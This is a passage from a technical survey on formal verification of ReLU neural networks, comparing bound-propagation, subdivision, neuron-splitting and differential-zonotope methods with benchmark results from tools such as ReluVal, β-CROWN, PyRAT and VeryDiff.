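In 2019 Salman and co-authors showed that this limit applies to a broad family of methods that relax each neuron separately, including Fast-Lin and CROWN. The best possible result in the family comes from a linear program that describes each unstable neuron by the triangle around its graph and uses hidden-neuron ranges computed with the same kind of program. They solved such programs on many networks, which took a great deal of computation, and found that a large gap to the true robustness often remained.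 They called this gap a convex relaxation barrier.

Weng and colleagues' experiments from the year before had already suggested this. On an MNIST network with three layers of 20 neurons, they compared average certified radii with the exact values from Reluplex. Fast-Lin certified 0.0229, the full linear program certified 0.0246, and the exact value was 0.0682. The linear program, which uses the best single-neuron relaxation, thus closed only about 4 percent of the gap between Fast-Lin and the exact value. To do better, a verifier has to consider several neurons jointly or split the problem into cases.

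### Fresh variables

In 2020, Paulsen and co-authors introduced a compromise between forward propagation and full back-substitution in NeuroDiff, a tool for comparing two networks. Kern and colleagues adapted this compromise to single networks in DPNeurifyFV, whose name stands for Neurify with DeepPoly's lines and fresh variables.

DPNeurifyFV propagates symbolic intervals forward. At selected unstable neurons, it stores the two expressions that bound the neuron and uses a new variable for the neuron's value. Terms containing this variable can then cancel in later layers. To compute a numeric bound, the method replaces each remaining variable with its stored upper or lower expression, depending on the sign of its coefficient.

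In the two-neuron example with lower slope 0, introducing one fresh variable v for h₂ is enough to make the range of s + d exact. The upper expressions are 0.5x + 0.5 + v for s and 0.5x + 0.5 − v for d. When they are added, v cancels and leaves x + 1. The lower expressions, v and −v, sum to 0. The resulting range is [0, 2], while ordinary forward propagation gave [−1, 2].

A fresh variable v resembles a noise symbol, but it stands for a neuron's whole value, not just an error, so its lower and upper lines can have different slopes. But the stored expressions contain only the network's inputs. If two later neurons also become fresh variables, their stored expressions no longer record that both depend on v, so v cannot cancel in their difference.

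Too many fresh variables can therefore make the bounds worse. NeuroDiff assigns them to the earliest unstable neurons. On one ACAS Xu network, Kern and colleagues found that adding variables this way tightened the output bound at first but loosened it considerably as their number grew. The problem disappeared when they limited the share of neurons per layer that could receive one. Within a layer, they prioritize unstable neurons with wide ranges, because using both bounds of such a neuron at once loosens the bounds most.

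They tested the method on 180 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 60 seconds each, together with a procedure that splits the input box:

| Verifier | Problems solved | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| DPNeurifyFV | 178 | 53 |
| with NeuroDiff's choice of variables | 178 | 76 |
| without the new splitting rule | 177 | 346 |
| without fresh variables | 169 | 1,391 |
| ZoPE (zonotopes) | 176 | 206 |
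| nnenum | 175 | 1,048 |

Removing the fresh variables had by far the largest effect. DPNeurifyFV was about four times as fast as ZoPE, which propagates zonotopes and splits the widest input. But without its new splitting rule, DPNeurifyFV was slower than ZoPE, so this speedup does not show that fresh variables give better bounds than zonotopes. The networks also have only five inputs, which suits both input splitting and symbolic intervals.

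### A comparison on six networks

Szász and Bánhelyi (2024), in *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*, compared four kinds of propagation on the same networks. They used six networks published with the verifier ERAN, with three to six layers and 50 to 1,024 neurons per layer, and measured the width of the output bounds. The following widths are for two of the networks, both trained without special measures for robustness:

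| Method | 4 × 1,024, input width 0.02 | 4 × 1,024, input width 0.1 | 6 × 500, input width 0.02 | 6 × 500, input width 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive intervals | 1,088.51 | 5,385.14 | 35.15 | 315.58 |
| Symbolic propagation | 1.20 | 4.85 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Affine propagation | 9.35 | 843.41 | 0.19 | 131.77 |
| Separate bounds | 123.84 | 2,260.3 | 2.83 | 101.89 |

Symbolic propagation gave the narrowest bounds on all six networks at both input widths. On average, naive interval bounds were about 510 times as wide as the symbolic bounds at input width 0.02 and 578 times as wide at 0.1. For the network with 1,024 neurons per layer, symbolic propagation took 0.092 seconds on a CPU, compared with 0.058 seconds for naive intervals.

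On the largest network, the affine version's bounds are about 8 times as wide as the symbolic version's at input width 0.02 and 174 times as wide at 0.1. This is surprising because both versions use DeepZ's line. The symbolic version represents an unstable ReLU as λx plus a new variable in [0, λ|l|], and the affine version shifts and rescales this variable to lie in [−1, 1]. This changes only the notation, so by the argument for Fast-Lin and DeepZ the two should give the same bounds up to rounding. Szász and Bánhelyi do not explain the difference.

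A possible cause is their formula for the affine version, which gives the new noise symbol the interval coefficient [0, λ|l|/2] when the single number λ|l|/2 would suffice. As in Hansen's arithmetic, interval coefficients do not cancel. In the two-neuron example, they would widen the range of s + d from [−1, 2] to [−1.25, 2.25], because the two contributions from h₂ would no longer cancel. The loss would occur at every unstable neuron, and wider inputs make more neurons unstable, which fits the growth of the gap. If this explanation is correct, the figures reflect this implementation and are weak evidence about affine arithmetic in general.

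The results for separate bounds do not carry over to CROWN either. Szász and Bánhelyi bound an unstable neuron by 0 from below and by the chord from above, and propagate both expressions forward. CROWN adapts the lower slope to the neuron's range and substitutes backward, so errors from the same neuron can cancel. Without that cancellation, the separate bounds were about 100 times as wide as the symbolic ones on the largest network at input width 0.02, even though no neuron's lower bound was negative.

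## Subdividing the input and splitting neurons

Relaxing each neuron separately limits how tight the bounds over the whole input box can be, however well the method chooses the lines that bound each neuron. Dividing the problem into cases and bounding each one can give tighter bounds than this limit allows. Interval analysts divide the input box into smaller boxes. Network verifiers do this too, but they can also split the problem by whether a neuron is active, which works much better on images.

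### Cutting the box

Subdivision cuts the input box into smaller boxes, bounds the function on each and takes the union of the results. The union is sound because the smaller boxes cover the original one. For x(10 − x) on [3, 5], interval arithmetic gives [15, 35], while the true range is [21, 25]. Cutting at 4 gives [18, 28] and [20, 30], whose union is [18, 30]. With N equal pieces, the excess width is 16/N for plain intervals and 4/N² for the mean-value form. Reducing it to 0.01 takes 1,600 pieces with plain intervals and 20 with the mean-value form.

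Equal pieces are often wasteful, because some parts of the box need finer cuts than others. *Theoretical rate of convergence for interval inclusion functions* (Scholz, 2011) describes the usual alternative, branch and bound, for minimising a function. The program keeps a list of boxes with their lower bounds and records the smallest function value found so far. It repeatedly splits the box with the lowest bound, then deletes every box whose lower bound rules out improving on the smallest value by more than a chosen tolerance. When the list is empty, the smallest value found is within the tolerance of the true minimum.

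A verifier only has to compare each bound with a fixed threshold. It discards a box once the bound proves the property there, splits a box whose bound is inconclusive, and stops if it finds an input that violates the property.

The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of inputs. If n inputs are each cut k times, there are k + 1 pieces per input and

(k + 1)ⁿ

boxes in total. One cut per input makes 32 boxes for five inputs and 1,024 for ten. Nine cuts per input make 100,000 boxes for five inputs and 10 billion for ten. Discarding boxes early avoids many of these, but Scholz still considers the algorithm suitable only for problems with up to six or ten variables.

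### The monotonicity test

The program does not need to subdivide an input if the derivative with respect to that input keeps one sign on the whole box, because the function then takes its smallest and largest values at the ends of the input's range. The program can replace the range with its two endpoints, which leaves a problem with one fewer input. For x(10 − x) on [3, 5], this gives the exact range, as the mean-value form with two centers did.

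The test is also sound for ReLU networks, because the interval Jacobian encloses the slopes between any two points of the box, including points on opposite sides of a kink. In the two-neuron example, d and s + d pass the test, but the derivative enclosure for s contains both positive and negative values, so the verifier has to cut.

### ReluVal's refinement

ReluVal combines these two techniques with its symbolic intervals. If the bounds on a box are inconclusive, it runs the network on the midpoint to look for a violation. If it finds none, it bisects one input and repeats the analysis on both halves. To choose the input, it computes an interval Jacobian, multiplies each entry's largest absolute value by the width of the corresponding input, and bisects the input with the largest product. Wang and colleagues took this rule, called the smear function, from Kearfott's work on interval optimisation.

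The choice of which input to cut matters even in ReluVal's small aircraft example, where the output is (2x + 3y) − (x + y), with x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5], and must not exceed 20. Plain interval arithmetic gives [0, 22]. Cutting y at 3 gives [2, 16] and [6, 20], which proves the property, but cutting x at 5 leaves an upper bound of 21. ReluVal's rule multiplies each input's derivative by the width of its interval, which gives 1 × 2 = 2 for x and 2 × 4 = 8 for y, so it picks y. Both derivatives are positive, so the monotonicity test would have given the exact range, [6, 16], without any cut.

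Wang and colleagues also prove that cutting every input range into N pieces shrinks the error at least as fast as 1/N. Their formula for the union includes only the N boxes along the diagonal of the input box, but covering the whole box takes Nⁿ boxes, where n is the number of inputs.

They tested ReluVal on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have only five inputs. The average speedup of 200 over the solver-based verifier Reluplex hides large differences between properties:

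| Property | Networks | Reluplex (seconds) | ReluVal (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | over 443,560 (timeout) | 14,603 |
| 2 | 34 | 123,420 | 117,243 |
| 3 | 42 | 35,040 | 19,019 |
| 9 | 1 | 116,442 | 15,640 |
| 10 | 1 | 23,683 | 11 |
| 12 | 1 | 2,556 | 0.1 |

On property 1, Reluplex ran for more than five days without an answer, and ReluVal finished in about four hours. On property 2, the two tools took almost the same time. Some of ReluVal's advantage may come from parallel computing, since processor cores can check different boxes independently.

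Compared with plain intervals and bisection, symbolic intervals reduced the average number of successive cuts by up to 49 percent and the running time by up to 99.99 percent. The running time fell much more than the number of cuts because each further level of cuts can double the number of boxes. Using gradients to choose which input to cut saved up to 96 percent of the time, and the monotonicity test saved 17 percent on average.

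Subdivision can also locate the unsafe part of a box. In one test, Wang and colleagues fixed four of the inputs and varied the distance to the intruder from 400 to 10,000. ReluVal cut this range into 262,144 intervals and proved 163,915 of them safe. Distances up to about 6,402 were safe, and violations occurred beyond that.

### Why images need a different kind of split

The results were weaker on an MNIST network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 512 neurons. ReluVal proved 956 of 1,000 images robust when each pixel could change by 1, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and 721 when it could change by 2. When each pixel could change by 5, it proved 39.4 percent of 5,000 images robust.

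Halving the range of every pixel would make 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶. Halving only a few ranges helps very little. Suppose a neuron in the first layer depends equally on all 784 pixels. Halving the range of one pixel narrows the neuron's input range by 1/1,568, or 0.06 percent. Halving the ranges of 20 pixels makes about a million boxes, but on each of them the neuron's input range is only 1.3 percent narrower than before, so most unstable neurons will remain unstable.

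Subdividing the input is easier for ACAS Xu because splitting one of its five inputs affects a large share of every neuron's range. It could also be easier for images if a few pixels determined most of the output, but when a perturbation affects every pixel, its influence is usually spread across many of them.

### Cutting at the kink

In the two-neuron example, if we cut x in [−1, 1] at 0, one hidden neuron is active and the other is inactive on each half. Every method then gives the exact ranges of s and d. Only plain intervals remain loose for s + d, because they don't capture the dependence between s and d on the left half.

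Now cut at 0.3 instead. On the right part, [0.3, 1], both neurons are stable. On the left part, [−1, 0.3], both are still unstable, and DeepZ's line for ReLU(x) has an error term of

0.3 / (2 · 1.3) ≈ 0.115.

The zonotope range for d on the left part is about [−1.23, 0.53], while the true range is [−1, 0.3]. The lower bound for s is −0.16, which is worse than the bound of 0 that DeepZ proved on the uncut box. A verifier should therefore keep the old bounds and intersect them with the new ones.

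Bisection cuts at 0 only because the range is symmetric about 0. With several inputs, a neuron's kink usually lies along a slanted plane that no cut parallel to the axes can follow. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) gives an example with inputs x and y in [0, 1] and hidden neurons h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(y − x). The output h₁ + h₂ is the larger of x and y, so it never exceeds 1.

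The neuron h₂ has its kink along the diagonal y = x. However finely we cut the square parallel to its sides, some box contains the corner (1, 1). If this box has side lengths p and q, the chord for h₂ gives the output an upper bound of

1 + pq / (p + q),

which is always above 1. Bisection could prove a bound of 1.01 by cutting the boxes near this corner down to sides of 1/64, but it can never prove the exact bound.

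Splitting the neuron solves the problem by dividing it into two cases. If y − x ≥ 0, then h₂ = y − x and the output is x + (y − x) = y. If y − x ≤ 0, then h₂ = 0 and the output is x. The output is at most 1 in both cases.

### Splitting a neuron into two cases

To split a neuron, the verifier generally picks an unstable one with input z and considers the cases z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0 separately. The neuron outputs 0 in the first case and z in the second, so its approximation error disappears in both. A condition on z can restrict hundreds of pixels at once, whereas an input cut restricts only one. Lemesle and colleagues trace neuron splitting to Reluplex and write that every state-of-the-art verifier now uses it.

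With U unstable neurons there can be up to 2ᵁ cases, but the verifier stops splitting a case once its bound proves the property. If it has fixed every neuron's state, the network is an affine function subject to linear constraints, and a linear program gives the exact minimum. Ignoring rounding errors, the method therefore always reaches an answer given enough time.

The order of the splits strongly affects the number of cases. Zonotopes offer a convenient score for choosing which neuron to split, because each unstable neuron has its own noise symbol, whose coefficient in the output measures how much error the neuron contributes. PyRAT multiplies this coefficient by an estimate of how much the split would change the neuron. The score ignores any later neurons that the split would also make stable, a weakness Lemesle and colleagues acknowledge.

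### Keeping the condition

A verifier that fixes a neuron as active also needs to impose the condition z ≥ 0, because without it the bounds can be looser than with no split. Suppose we split h₁ in the two-neuron example and set h₁ = x for the active case, but still let x vary over [−1, 1]. Then h₂ remains unstable, and the zonotope range for d is [−2, 1.5], which is wider than the [−1.5, 1.5] that DeepZ gave without a split. The true range in the active case is [0, 1]. Adding the condition x ≥ 0 makes h₂ inactive, and the result is exact.

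With one input, an affine form can include this condition by changing the range of x to [0, 1], but this generally doesn't work with two inputs. In the example with the larger of x and y, the inputs have the forms 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ and 0.5 + 0.5ε₂, so the condition y ≥ x becomes ε₂ ≥ ε₁. This cuts the square of possible noise values along its diagonal and leaves a triangle, which is not a zonotope because it is not centrally symmetric. Narrowing the ranges of the individual symbols doesn't help, because the smallest box around the triangle is the original square.

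Constrained zonotopes can store such conditions among their linear inequalities. For a form c + Σⱼ gⱼεⱼ under the conditions bₖ + Σⱼ aₖⱼεⱼ ≥ 0, PyRAT's multipliers βₖ ≥ 0 give the lower bound

c − Σₖ βₖbₖ − Σⱼ |gⱼ − Σₖ βₖaₖⱼ|.

The best choice of multipliers gives the exact minimum of the form under the conditions.

For example, suppose another output of the same network computes h₁ + 2h₂. When h₂ is active, this is 2y − x. Its minimum over the square is −1, at x = 1 and y = 0, but the condition y ≥ x excludes this point. As an affine form, 2y − x is 0.5 − 0.5ε₁ + ε₂, and the condition is −0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ ≥ 0. With the multiplier 1, the lower bound is

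0.5 − |−0.5 + 0.5| − |1 − 0.5| = 0,

which is the true minimum.

β-CROWN, published in 2021, uses the same multipliers with linear bounds instead of zonotopes. During back-substitution, it subtracts β times the neuron's input from the expression for the lower bound if the neuron is active, and adds it if the neuron is inactive. In the example, y − x is nonnegative, so

2y − x ≥ 2y − x − β(y − x) = (2 − β)y + (β − 1)x.

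At β = 1 the right side is y, whose minimum is again 0. β-CROWN improves the multipliers by gradient ascent, much as α-CROWN does with the slopes of the lower lines, and the tool α,β-CROWN combines the two. Gradient ascent avoids solving a linear program for every case, so a graphics processor can bound many cases at once.

### Case distinctions inside zonotopes

ZonoDual (Jordan and colleagues) makes some of these case distinctions without branching on the whole network. It gives each layer two copies of its input values and uses multipliers to penalise differences between the copies. The problem then separates into smaller ones, each of which minimises a linear function of z and ReLU(z) over a zonotope containing the possible values of z for one layer.

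These smaller problems are still NP-hard, so ZonoDual first divides each layer's neurons into pairs. The joint range of a pair is a polygon, and both ReLUs are linear in each quadrant. The minimum must therefore lie at a corner of the polygon, at a point where an edge crosses an axis, or at the origin. With m noise symbols, the polygon has at most 2m corners, and ZonoDual can list all these candidate points in time proportional to m log m.

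In the two-neuron example, the polygon for the inputs x and −x is just the segment from (−1, 1) to (1, −1). The candidates are its two ends and the origin, and evaluating them gives exact ranges for s, d and s + d. In deeper networks ZonoDual is still inexact, because it ignores dependence between different pairs and because the layers have separate copies of the same values. Merging pairs into larger groups keeps more of the dependence. On the 960-neuron MNIST network, medium-sized groups raised the lower bound from −16.52 to −11.73 and took 1.4 seconds longer.

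Jordan and colleagues compare the share of MNIST images verified by ZonoDual with published figures for other methods, including PRIMA, which relaxes several neurons jointly:

| Network and threshold | CROWN | ZonoDual | PRIMA | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 100, ε = 0.026 | 16.0% (1 s) | 28.5% (24 s) | 51.0% (159 s) | 69.9% (102 s) |
| 8 × 200, ε = 0.015 | 25.9% (6 s) | 29.7% (26 s) | 62.4% (395 s) | 73.5% (95 s) |
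| Small convolutional, ε = 0.12 | 15.8% (3 s) | 52.6% (38 s) | 59.8% (42 s) | 72.7% (7 s) |

ZonoDual ran without branching, so it and β-CROWN are not equivalent methods. CROWN and β-CROWN are more closely related, and the large gap between their results suggests that the search over cases matters more than the linear bounds alone. The times are only roughly comparable because Jordan and colleagues took the other methods' results from the β-CROWN paper.

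An affine arithmetic decision diagram represents the cases as a binary tree. Each inner node tests whether an affine form is at least 0, and each leaf contains an affine form that holds under all the conditions on the path to it. The leaves share their noise symbols, so linear layers can still cancel common terms. For a ReLU, the program tests whether the input is at least 0, keeps the input's affine form on the branch where it is, and writes 0 on the other. In the two-neuron example, the test for ReLU(x) also determines the state of ReLU(−x), so the tree needs only two leaves. In the worst case, the number of leaves doubles at every ReLU.

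*Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks With Device Mismatch Variations*, by Abu-Haeyeh, Bartelsmeier and colleagues, uses these diagrams for networks built as analog circuits, whose components differ slightly from their specifications. On a flower-classification network with eight hidden neurons, 63 of 75 test cases were verified with diagrams and 59 with zonotopes. The diagrams were also faster, taking 0.18 seconds compared with 0.27. However, the two programs were written in different languages, so the times don't establish that diagrams need less computation, and a network with eight hidden neurons is too small to test the exponential worst case well.

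### Slanted cuts of the input

Hjort and Rezine combine input cuts with neuron splits in their tool DCut. DCut cuts the input space along the plane where a neuron's symbolic bound is zero, rather than parallel to an axis. If a deeper neuron has different lower and upper expressions, the cuts produce up to three regions. The neuron is active where the lower expression is nonnegative, inactive where the upper expression is nonpositive, and possibly still unstable in between.

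DCut then rotates the coordinates so that one axis is perpendicular to the cut, and uses linear programs to find a box around each region. These linear programs contain only the inputs and the cuts made so far, so they stay much smaller than one for the whole network.

The rotated box can be loose. In the example that computes the larger of x and y, the box around the region y ≥ x gives an upper bound of 1.5 for the output. The analysis has now established that h₂ is active in that region. DCut keeps this fact and repeats the analysis in the original coordinates, which gives the exact upper bound of 1.

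On ACAS Xu, DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal in 93.53 percent of the test cases. For one case of property 1, the number of verified subproblems fell from 621,592 to 17,532, and for one case of property 3 it fell from 33,000 to 64. But DCut was faster in only 11.58 percent of the cases, because solving the linear programs takes time. DCut also uses Neurify's tighter lines for unstable neurons, while ReluVal uses constants, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the slanted cuts. Some of the reduction probably comes from the tighter lines.

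### Input and neuron splits in PyRAT

PyRAT supports both kinds of splitting, which allows a more direct comparison. Lemesle and colleagues ran it on three sets of problems and counted how many properties it proved or refuted:

| Problems | Number of inputs | Constrained zonotopes, no splits | With input splits | With neuron splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (186) | 5 | 55 | 185 | 125 |
| LinearizeNN (60) | 4 | 10 | 60 | 19 |
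| CIFAR-100 (100) | 3,072 | 20 | 20 | 44 |

Input splits were clearly better than neuron splits for networks with four or five inputs. LinearizeNN has up to 500 unstable neurons, so there are far more neurons to split than inputs. On the CIFAR-100 images, input splits increased the total time from 262 to 8,216 seconds without settling any more properties, while neuron splits settled 24 more.

Plain zonotopes with input splits settled 178 ACAS Xu properties, only seven fewer than constrained zonotopes. The better bounds did not save time on a network with seven inputs that detects failures in the mooring lines of offshore platforms. For one property, constraints reduced the number of analyses from 10,113 to 2,967, and neuron splits reduced it to 1,067, but a constrained analysis took about five times as long as a plain one. For all four properties together, plain zonotopes with input splits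 and constrained zonotopes with neuron splits both took about 95 seconds.

Hybrid zonotopes took only 6.3 seconds on the mooring-line network, which has 75 hidden neurons. On the larger ACAS Xu networks, their mixed-integer solver often timed out, and PyRAT left 150 of the 186 properties undecided.

### Results from VNN-COMP

The yearly competition VNN-COMP compares complete tools on many kinds of networks. In 2025, eight teams took part on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The tools ran on cloud computers of equal cost, and the teams had to choose their settings before the organisers published the final test problems.

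Combining linear bounds with splitting has been the most successful approach. α,β-CROWN won every competition from 2021 to 2024, according to Lemesle and colleagues. MN-BaB also combines the two, and adds relaxations that cover several neurons jointly.

PyRAT, the most successful zonotope tool in these results, came third in 2023 and second in 2024. Two other entrants, NNV and nnenum, use star sets, which also combine zonotopes with linear constraints but rely on linear programming to compute bounds.

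A tool's ranking depends on its programming and the range of networks it supports as well as its bounds, so rankings are only indirect evidence about linear bounds and zonotopes. In the 2024 results, PyRAT had about 500 more timeouts than α,β-CROWN, and about 400 of these were on properties that were true. Lemesle and colleagues found that PyRAT did particularly well on networks with few inputs, which they attribute to fast zonotope bounds and well-chosen input splits. It fell behind on problems with many inputs, such as CIFAR-100, which they attribute to how it chooses which neurons to split.

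## Shared symbols across two networks or two inputs

Some verification questions compare two computations. An engineer who has removed weights from a network to make it faster may want to know whether it still gives the same answers. Another may want to know whether two similar inputs always get the same class. Sharing symbols between the two computations helps mostly because common terms cancel when one result is subtracted from the other, just as x − x equals 0 in affine arithmetic.

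### Why two output ranges are not enough

Suppose two copies of the same network both have the exact output range [2, 8] on some box. As with x − x, subtracting the ranges gives [−6, 6] instead of 0, and tighter bounds cannot help because the ranges are already exact. The width of the difference is the sum of the two widths, so it is small only on boxes where neither output varies much. To prove that the copies differ by at most 0.1, a verifier that subtracts ranges would have to split the box until the output varied by at most 0.1 on each piece. This takes at least 60 pieces, and usually far more with several inputs.

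If both networks start from the same affine forms for their inputs, subtracting their outputs cancels the common part. For example, the one-neuron networks ReLU(x) and ReLU(0.9x), with x in [1, 3], have output ranges [1, 3] and [0.9, 2.7]. Subtracting these ranges gives [−1.7, 2.1]. With x = 2 + ε₁, the outputs have the forms 2 + ε₁ and 1.8 + 0.9ε₁. Their difference is 0.2 + 0.1ε₁, which gives the exact range [0.1, 0.3].

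Sharing the input symbol helps much less when the neurons are unstable. For x in [−1, 1], DeepZ's rule gives

0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25η₁ and 0.225 + 0.45ε₁ + 0.225η₂.

The difference of these forms ranges over [−0.5, 0.55], while the true range is [0, 0.1]. The ε₁ terms nearly cancel, but the two error terms add up because each ReLU step created its own symbol.

A verifier cannot in general use one error symbol for both neurons. Doing so is sound in this example only because the second network is a scaled copy of the first, which makes η₁ and η₂ both equal 2|x| − 1. If the second network computed ReLU(x + 0.1) instead, then at x = −0.1, η₁ would be −0.8 and η₂ would be −1, so no single value would fit both forms.

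This problem occurs even when the two networks are identical. In an example from *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, subtracting their forms leaves a range of [−1, 1]. The example uses an error coefficient twice as large as DeepZ's formula requires, but the smaller coefficient would still leave [−0.5, 0.5].

### Tracking the difference

*Revisiting Differential Verification* solves this problem with differential zonotopes. For each pair of corresponding neurons, the verifier stores one affine form for the value x in the first network, one for the value y in the second, and one for their difference D = x − y. Both networks must have the same number of layers, but the layers can differ in width because the verifier can pad the narrower one with zeros. Paulsen and co-authors had already propagated differences in 2020 with symbolic intervals, in their tools ReluDiff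 and NeuroDiff.

The networks receive the same input, so D starts at 0. A linear layer with weights W₁ and bias b₁ in the first network, and W₂ and b₂ in the second, changes the difference to

W₁D + (W₁ − W₂)y + (b₁ − b₂).

The first term carries the existing difference forward, and the other two add the difference introduced by this layer. The rule is exact. It multiplies y only by the difference of the weights, so the error symbols in y get small coefficients when the networks are similar.

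For a ReLU, the rule depends on the stability of both neurons:

| First neuron | Second neuron | ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) | New symbol for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | 0 | no |
| active | active | D | no |
| active | inactive | x | no |
| inactive | active | −y | no |
| unstable | inactive | ReLU(x), from the first network's form | no |
| inactive | unstable | −ReLU(y), from the second network's form | no |
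| unstable | active | D + ReLU(−x) | yes |
| active | unstable | D − ReLU(−y) | yes |
| unstable | unstable | between 0 and D | yes |

When one neuron is unstable and the other is active, the verifier uses the identity ReLU(x) = x + ReLU(−x) and replaces ReLU(−x) or ReLU(−y) with DeepZ's line and error term.

When both neurons are unstable, the difference of the outputs lies between 0 and D, because the slope of ReLU between any two points lies in [0, 1]. If D has the range [l, u] with l < 0 < u, its new form is

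λD − λl − μ + μη, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = max(−l, u)/2.

The error μ depends on the range of D, not on the ranges of x and y. Two neurons with nearly equal values therefore add little error, even if those values vary widely over the box.

In the one-neuron example with x in [−1, 1], D is 0.1ε₁ before the ReLU and 0.05ε₁ + 0.05η after it. Now let the first network multiply its neuron by an output weight of 2 and the second by 1.9. The linear rule gives 2D plus 0.1 times the second neuron's form:

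0.0225 + 0.145ε₁ + 0.1η + 0.0225η₂.

| Method | Difference after the ReLU | Difference after the output weights |
|---|---|---|
| True range | [0, 0.1] | [0, 0.29] |
| Subtracting intervals | [−0.9, 1] | [−1.71, 2] |
| Subtracting zonotopes with a shared input symbol | [−0.5, 0.55] | [−1, 1.145] |
| Tracking the difference | [−0.1, 0.1] | [−0.245, 0.29] |

### Equivalence of two networks

*Revisiting Differential Verification* implements this method in a tool called VeryDiff. It mainly checks ε-equivalence, which requires the two networks' outputs to differ by at most ε on the whole input box. If the bounds are inconclusive, VeryDiff splits the input box.

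The experiments used ACAS Xu and MNIST networks, with a pruned and sometimes retrained copy as the second network. α,β-CROWN and the solver-based verifier Marabou are general tools, while NNEquiv and MILPEquiv are specialised in equivalence but do not track differences. The table shows how many ε-equivalence properties each tool proved:

| Networks | VeryDiff | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NNEquiv | MILPEquiv |
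|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 150 | 121 | 110 | 37 | 16 |
| MNIST | 352 | 175 | 10 | 0 | not listed |

On the ACAS Xu problems that both tools solved, VeryDiff had a median speedup of 15x over α,β-CROWN. On MNIST the median was over 500x, but according to the paper this may be exaggerated, because α,β-CROWN spent 80 percent of its time refining neuron bounds. NeuroDiff checks a slightly different property, so the paper compares it with VeryDiff separately. In that comparison, VeryDiff proved 169 properties on ACAS Xu and NeuroDiff proved 121. On MNIST, VeryDiff proved 457 and NeuroDiff 410.

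These tools differ in many ways besides how they treat differences, so comparing VeryDiff with and without the tracked difference gives better evidence for the technique itself. On the MNIST networks, VeryDiff proved about 15 times as many ε-equivalence properties when it tracked the difference (a 1,430 percent increase).

Tracking did not help with top-1 equivalence, which requires both networks to choose the same class, and it made verification slower. Suppose class k leads class j by m₁ in the first network and by m₂ in the second, and the verifier has proved that m₁ and m₂ differ by at most 0.3. Top-1 equivalence assumes only that m₁ is at least 0. The verifier can then conclude only that m₂ is at least −0.3, so class j could still beat class k in the second network. According to the paper, this limitation applies to differential verification with any kind of bounds.

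A stronger assumption about the first network removes the obstacle. The paper therefore proposes a property that requires the same class only where the first network's confidence is at least some threshold p. Confidence here is the output of softmax. A confidence of at least p implies that the winning score leads every other score by at least

ln(p / (1 − p)).

For p = 0.9 this is ln 9, or about 2.2, so the verifier can tolerate a difference of up to 2.2 between m₁ and m₂. The condition is exact for two classes. With five classes, a lead of ln 9 over each of the others gives a confidence of only 9/13, or about 0.69, so the verifier also checks some inputs below the threshold. This keeps the method sound but makes some true properties harder to prove.

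For this property, the paper used networks that classify jets of particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where strict time limits make pruned networks attractive. VeryDiff proved 77 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 18. α,β-CROWN gave a guarantee for only ten networks. On three of these it matched VeryDiff's threshold, but that threshold was 1 − 10⁻⁷, so the guarantee covers very few inputs.

The speedups may shrink when the weights of the two networks differ more or when ReLU errors accumulate over many layers. VeryDiff cuts boxes only parallel to the axes, so it is not guaranteed to eventually reach an answer. It is also weaker at refuting equivalence. On MNIST it found 62 counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 110, probably because α,β-CROWN searches for them with adversarial attacks.

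### One network on two inputs

Global robustness, unlike local robustness, concerns every pair of nearby inputs in a large box. No useful classifier can assign the same class to both inputs in every such pair, because two inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* therefore restricts the property to confident classifications and checks it with TwoSafe, a tool built on VeryDiff.

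The weights are now the same in both computations, so the linear rule reduces to WD. But D no longer starts at 0, and its initial range depends on the forms chosen for the two inputs. Let x and y lie in [−1, 1] and differ by at most 0.1. If both inputs have the form ε₁, their difference is 0 and the analysis misses almost all pairs. If they have independent symbols, the difference ranges over [−2, 2]. Writing y as x + 0.1ε₂ is sound, but y can then reach 1.1, so the analysis may produce false counterexamples from outside [−1, 1].

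TwoSafe instead uses one shared symbol and one small separate symbol for each input:

x = 0.95ε₁ + 0.05ε₂ and y = 0.95ε₁ + 0.05ε₃.

The difference is 0.05ε₂ − 0.05ε₃, with range [−0.1, 0.1]. The paper calls this representation a differential halo zonotope and includes a computer-checked proof that it covers exactly the intended pairs.

On the two-neuron example, this encoding gives a familiar result. The tracked differences of h₁ and h₂ are

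0.5D + 0.05η₁ and −0.5D + 0.05η₂.

Adding them cancels D, so the change in s lies in [−0.1, 0.1], the exact range. Subtracting them gives [−0.2, 0.2] for the change in d, twice the true range. DeepZ's bounds on a single input were likewise exact for s and too wide for d. Without tracking, subtracting the forms for x and y would give [−1, 1] for the change in s and [−1.1, 1.1] for the change in d.

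A verifier that cut the interval at 0 for both inputs would miss pairs with one input on each side, so TwoSafe splits the range of a noise symbol instead. Cutting ε₁ at 0 produces the input intervals [−1, 0.05] and [−0.05, 1], whose overlap covers the missing pairs.

The paper tests two versions of the property. The asymmetric version requires every input near a confidently classified one to get the same class. The new symmetric version applies only if the network is confident about both inputs. It therefore allows a small change to turn a dog at 95 percent confidence into a cat at 60 percent, if the threshold is 80 percent. The table gives the lowest threshold at which TwoSafe proved each version, with a limit of two hours:

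| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | Largest change per input | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle jets | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 (0.7 s) | 0.8 (58 s) |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 (6,742 s) | 0.6 (6,914 s) |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 (1.4 s) | 0.6 (11 s) |
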